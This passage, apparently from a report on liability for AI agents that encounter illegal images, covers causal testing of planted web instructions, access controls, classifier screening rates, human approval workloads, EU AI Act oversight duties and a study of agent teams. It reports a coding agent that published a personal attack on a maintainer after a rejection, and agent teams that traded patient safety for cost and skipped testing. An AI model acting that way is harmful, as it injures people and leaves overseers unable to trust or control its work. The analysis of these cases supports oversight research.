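Repeating the step under controlled conditions is a better way to find out what caused a visit. An examiner could give the same version of the agent the same task 20 times with the suspected instruction on the page and 20 times without it. If the agent opened the link in 19 of the first 20 runs and in none of the others, the instruction very probably caused the visit, even if the agent gave a different reason. The examiner would have to disconnect the test from the internet and use a harmless image in place of the illegal one, because repeating the original step could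 download the illegal image again.

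## Human approval and limits on what an agent may do

After an agent downloads something illegal, logs help show who was responsible. Other controls can prevent the download, or at least keep the agent from passing the file on. These controls also affect who is responsible, because each one depends on somebody's decision, such as which websites to permit.

The simplest control for the research agent would be to stop its browser from loading pictures. Prices are usually text, so the agent could still do its job, and the planted image would never reach the cache. This would not suit a user who wanted photographs, and it would not work for the crawler or the image pipeline. The table shows how five broader controls would apply to the research agent.

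| Control | What it could prevent | Whose decision matters afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| List of permitted sites | Visits to addresses outside the list | Whoever put a site on the list or left it there |
| Narrow credentials | Posting or emailing the picture | Whoever gave the agent its access |
| Screening before storage | The cached copy, if the filter recognises the picture | Whoever chose the filter and its settings |
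| Approval before risky steps | Publication of a report containing the picture | The approver, and whoever set the approver's workload |
| A named person able to stop the agent | Further downloads after the first alert | That person, once they learn of the problem |

A list of permitted sites would have stopped the agent from following a planted instruction to another address, but it would not have kept out the planted image, because the tampered site was one of the 40 the agent had to visit. The list is also useful evidence, because a manager who leaves a site on it after a reviewer confirms illegal images from that site has taken a known risk, even though the agent chooses which pages to open.

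Credentials limit what an agent can do with what it finds. Darapaneni and colleagues distinguish access control, which covers the data a system can reach, from "action control", which covers what it may infer, which tools it may use and what it may do. Software applies action control at the moment the agent acts. An agent that can read web pages but not send email could still download an illegal picture, though it could not email it to anyone.

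Yao describes a case from February 2026 in which tighter limits would have helped. A coding agent wrote and published a personal attack on a software maintainer after its code contribution was rejected. Its operator had reportedly allowed it to find bugs, submit code and blog, and did not review the post. The operator may not have foreseen the attack, but chose to let the agent publish without review, and that choice is easier to criticise than the lack of foresight.

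### Screening a million files

Suppose a deployer uses a classifier to screen a million files, one of which is illegal. At the error rates used earlier for the crawler (99% of illegal files caught, 0.1% of legal ones wrongly flagged), the classifier would produce about 1,000 false alarms and, most likely, one correct alert.

The share of correct alerts depends heavily on where the files come from. If *p* is the fraction of files that are illegal, *c* the fraction of illegal files that the classifier catches and *f* the fraction of innocent files that it wrongly flags, the share of alerts that are correct is:

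*pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

| Share of files that are illegal | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.1% |
| One in 1,000 | 50% |
| One in 100 | 91% |

An alert about an ordinary website is probably a false alarm, but the same alert about a site where one picture in 100 is illegal is probably correct, so an engineer who ignores it is much harder to excuse. The table's figures hold only if the classifier has the same error rates on every site, which is unlikely. In the NudeNet dataset, for example, about one image in 1,000 was known or suspected CSAM, but nearly all the others were sexual too, so a classifier would probably have flagged far more than 0.1% of them.

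If a second classifier with independent errors checked the flagged files, the 1,000 false alarms would fall to about one, and the two together would still catch 98% of illegal files. In practice, both would probably misclassify the same family beach photos, so the improvement would be smaller.

Matching files against hashes of known material produces far fewer false alarms. An exact hash match is almost never wrong, and a perceptual hash only occasionally matches an innocent picture. But hash matching will miss the one illegal file among the million if that file is new. Any illegal picture the image pipeline generates will be new, so the retailer needs a classifier. The crawler's operator should use both methods and have a person review the hash matches first.

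People cannot easily review all the other alerts. The crawler's billion files would produce about a million of them, and one person reviewing 500 an hour would need 2,000 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work.

### Approving 500 actions an hour

Suppose the deployer of many research agents requires human approval before an agent opens a new site, downloads a document or publishes anything. One reviewer approves 500 actions an hour, or one every 7.2 seconds. For each action, the reviewer sees an address and the agent's stated reason. The reviewer approves a visit to the tampered rental site.

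The reviewer deliberately approved the download but did not know about the planted image and had no reason to expect it. A charge of knowing possession would therefore fail, and so would a charge under English law of making the image. The reviewer may still be blamed at work and in the press, because the log names them as the person who approved the download.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares a person who is blamed for an automated system's failure, despite having little control over it, to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming that person protects the system's reputation and the people who designed it. The paper is about how the public and the press assign blame, not about legal liability, but Elish argues that these perceptions can influence official reports and the law.

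Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A stuck valve let cooling water drain away, and operators made the accident worse by shutting off emergency pumps. The control room didn't directly display the water level in a crucial tank, and the operators relied on a misleading indirect reading. Managers had also ignored recurring problems with the filters whose blockage started the accident. Early news reports still focused on human error.

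Elish also discusses the fatal Uber crash of 2018. The safety driver was distracted, but Uber's software had misidentified the pedestrian, and the car's factory-installed emergency braking was off while that software was driving. The driver and the Three Mile Island operators did make mistakes, so "little control" is a matter of degree. The idea is most useful as a reason to keep investigating after someone has found the nearest human error.

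Blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had not delivered the dose. Elish notes that the accidents became public only after months of inquiries had found the manufacturer at fault. A person who reviews an AI agent's actions would also benefit if investigators examined the approval screen and the reviewer's workload before the deployer announced who was to blame.

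*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out two conditions for real human control. The first, tracking, is that the system responds to the human reasons that matter in the circumstances. The paper gives the example of a classifier that failed this condition because it seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background. An image filter that had learned to flag beaches would fail in the same way.

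The second condition, tracing, is that at least one person involved in designing or using the system meets both of these requirements at the same time:

- They understand, or are in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have.
- They understand, or are in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an autonomous weapon whose programmers know its limits but think the commander is responsible for using it. The commander accepts responsibility but overestimates what the weapon can do. There is a responsibility gap because neither the programmers nor the commander both know the weapon's limits and accept responsibility for its use.

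The reviewer could meet both requirements and still have almost no control. The reviewer could learn in training that agents sometimes open tampered pages, and the employer could make clear that reviewers answer for their approvals. But nobody can inspect a web page properly in 7.2 seconds. Read literally, the tracing condition covers what people understand but not how much time they have.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven partly answer this objection. They say control requires people who can prevent unwanted outcomes, and that designers must let users check whether a system allows them to do their duty. They also explain how responsibility can trace back to an earlier decision, as when a drunk driver is responsible for choosing to drink before driving. Here it traces back to the manager who set the pace of 500 approvals an hour, provided the manager knew or should have known what the job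 involved.

A person who approves an AI system's work is more clearly responsible for it when they could have checked it. Yao discusses *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers could have looked up the decisions, and they kept defending the citations after others questioned whether the cases existed. The court found that the lawyers had abandoned their role as gatekeepers. They were not in a moral crumple zone, because checking citations was an ordinary part of their job.

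The deployer could improve its approval system by asking the reviewer for fewer decisions. If fixed rules handled 490 of the 500 actions, the reviewer would have six minutes for each of the other ten. Those ten should include publication, because the reviewer can then see the finished document. Approving a visit is much less useful, since the reviewer must decide before seeing the page. A reviewer who finds the planted image in a document would then know about it, so the deployer would also need a procedure for reporting it.

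### What the AI Act requires

The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out the AI Act's rule on human oversight. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing them must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
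- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely with a button or similar procedure.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk.

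Like the Act's logging rules, these duties start in December 2027 for most stand-alone high-risk systems, and they would cover the research agent only if someone used it for a listed purpose such as recruitment. Neither article sets a maximum workload, but an employer would struggle to argue that someone approving 500 actions an hour had the necessary support or could oversee the agent effectively.

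*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) finds that there is still no clear standard for when oversight is effective or when overseers recognise their own automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act concentrates on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, warning a reviewer about automation bias does not give them more time to think if they have a quota to meet.

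When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the Act requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it. Some exceptions apply to law enforcement and border control. A similar rule for image filters could protect people from false accusations, but it would also expose a second person to any illegal picture.

### A safety lead in a team of agents

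A deployer might use another AI agent instead of a person to do the checking. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager agent and eight coding agents, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. In one task, the agents built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. They could not meet both goals, so they had to choose between patient safety and lower costs.

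Teams of agents generally chose less safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's software caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's software did. With Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about one point.

The researchers then tried different ways of organising the team. In some runs, one coding agent was the "safety lead", responsible for the safety of the whole system and allowed to change any file. In other runs, the manager wrote a safety document for the team before dividing up the work. A second task was to build a news recommender, and the researchers measured its safety by how little misinformation it recommended. The table gives the average improvement over an ordinary team, in percentage points.

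| Arrangement | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 12 |
| Team with a group chat | 13 (not statistically significant) | 4 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 2 (not statistically significant) |
| Team with a safety document | 15 | 5 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 32 | 9 |

On the sepsis task, agents in ordinary teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software, notice that it was missing patients or try to fix it. Statistically, those three behaviours accounted for 84% of the difference between teams and single agents. The researchers did not assign the behaviours at random, so this does not prove that they caused the difference. Telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably remove the difference, which suggests a specific role worked better than a general reminder.

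The results support giving one participant both the task of checking the whole system and the power to change it. In a company where one department runs the research agent, another runs the filter and a third keeps the logs, a named manager with that task and power could catch problems that each department assumes another will handle. Without the power to stop the agent, that manager could become a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. The safety lead in the experiment was software, which a court could not hold responsible. The experiment therefore does not show that naming a human would produce the same improvement, or that people would work more carefully if they faced legal liability.

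### The incentive not to look

Monitoring can create legal risk for the firm that does it. If an employee reads a correct alert and the firm keeps the file, the firm may be guilty of possession. A competitor that never looked can still say it did not know. The law may therefore reward the less careful firm.

This incentive is strongest for the crawler's operator in the United States. If its staff reviewed every alert, they would find about 990 illegal files, and neither the federal defence for one or two images nor the protection for online service providers would cover the operator. If nobody reviewed the alerts, a prosecutor could rely only on the size of the collection, which is probably not enough.

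Courts treat wilful blindness as knowledge. This discourages firms from switching off a filter that has found illegal material, but it gives them much less reason to install one.

English law gives firms a better reason to screen for illegal material. An operator charged with possessing an illegal image may have to prove that it had no cause to suspect the image was illegal, and a record of regular screening would help. A firm can also be liable in negligence for risks it should have noticed. In both cases, a filter can be evidence of care even if it misses one file.

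The EU's new rule for image generators does not depend on whether the provider knows about a particular file. *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) gives 2 December 2026 as the start date for bans on AI systems that generate CSAM or non-consensual intimate images. According to the preamble to the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), a provider can break the ban without intending its system to produce such material, if the material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards, such as filters, usage restrictions and ways to detect abuse. The provider must consider foreseeable misuse as well as known misuse, so ignoring complaints would not help it.

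The retailer would not be in breach the first time the generator accidentally produced an illegal picture, because the ban on deployers covers only deliberate use. The generator's developer might not be in breach either if the picture was a one-in-a-million result that nobody could reproduce. The developer would have a much weaker defence if the same product description regularly led to illegal pictures.

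These bans do not cover the crawler, which generates nothing. Its operator could reduce its legal risk by having the software discard every flagged file before storing it, without anyone opening it. At the error rates in the screening example, the operator would lose about a million innocent pictures out of a billion and keep only about ten illegal ones. Nobody at the firm would know what any particular file showed, so nobody would report new images to the police, even though some might show children whom investigators could still help. Other firms would have much less reason to discard such files unseen if they had the protection that providers already have when they report in good faith.
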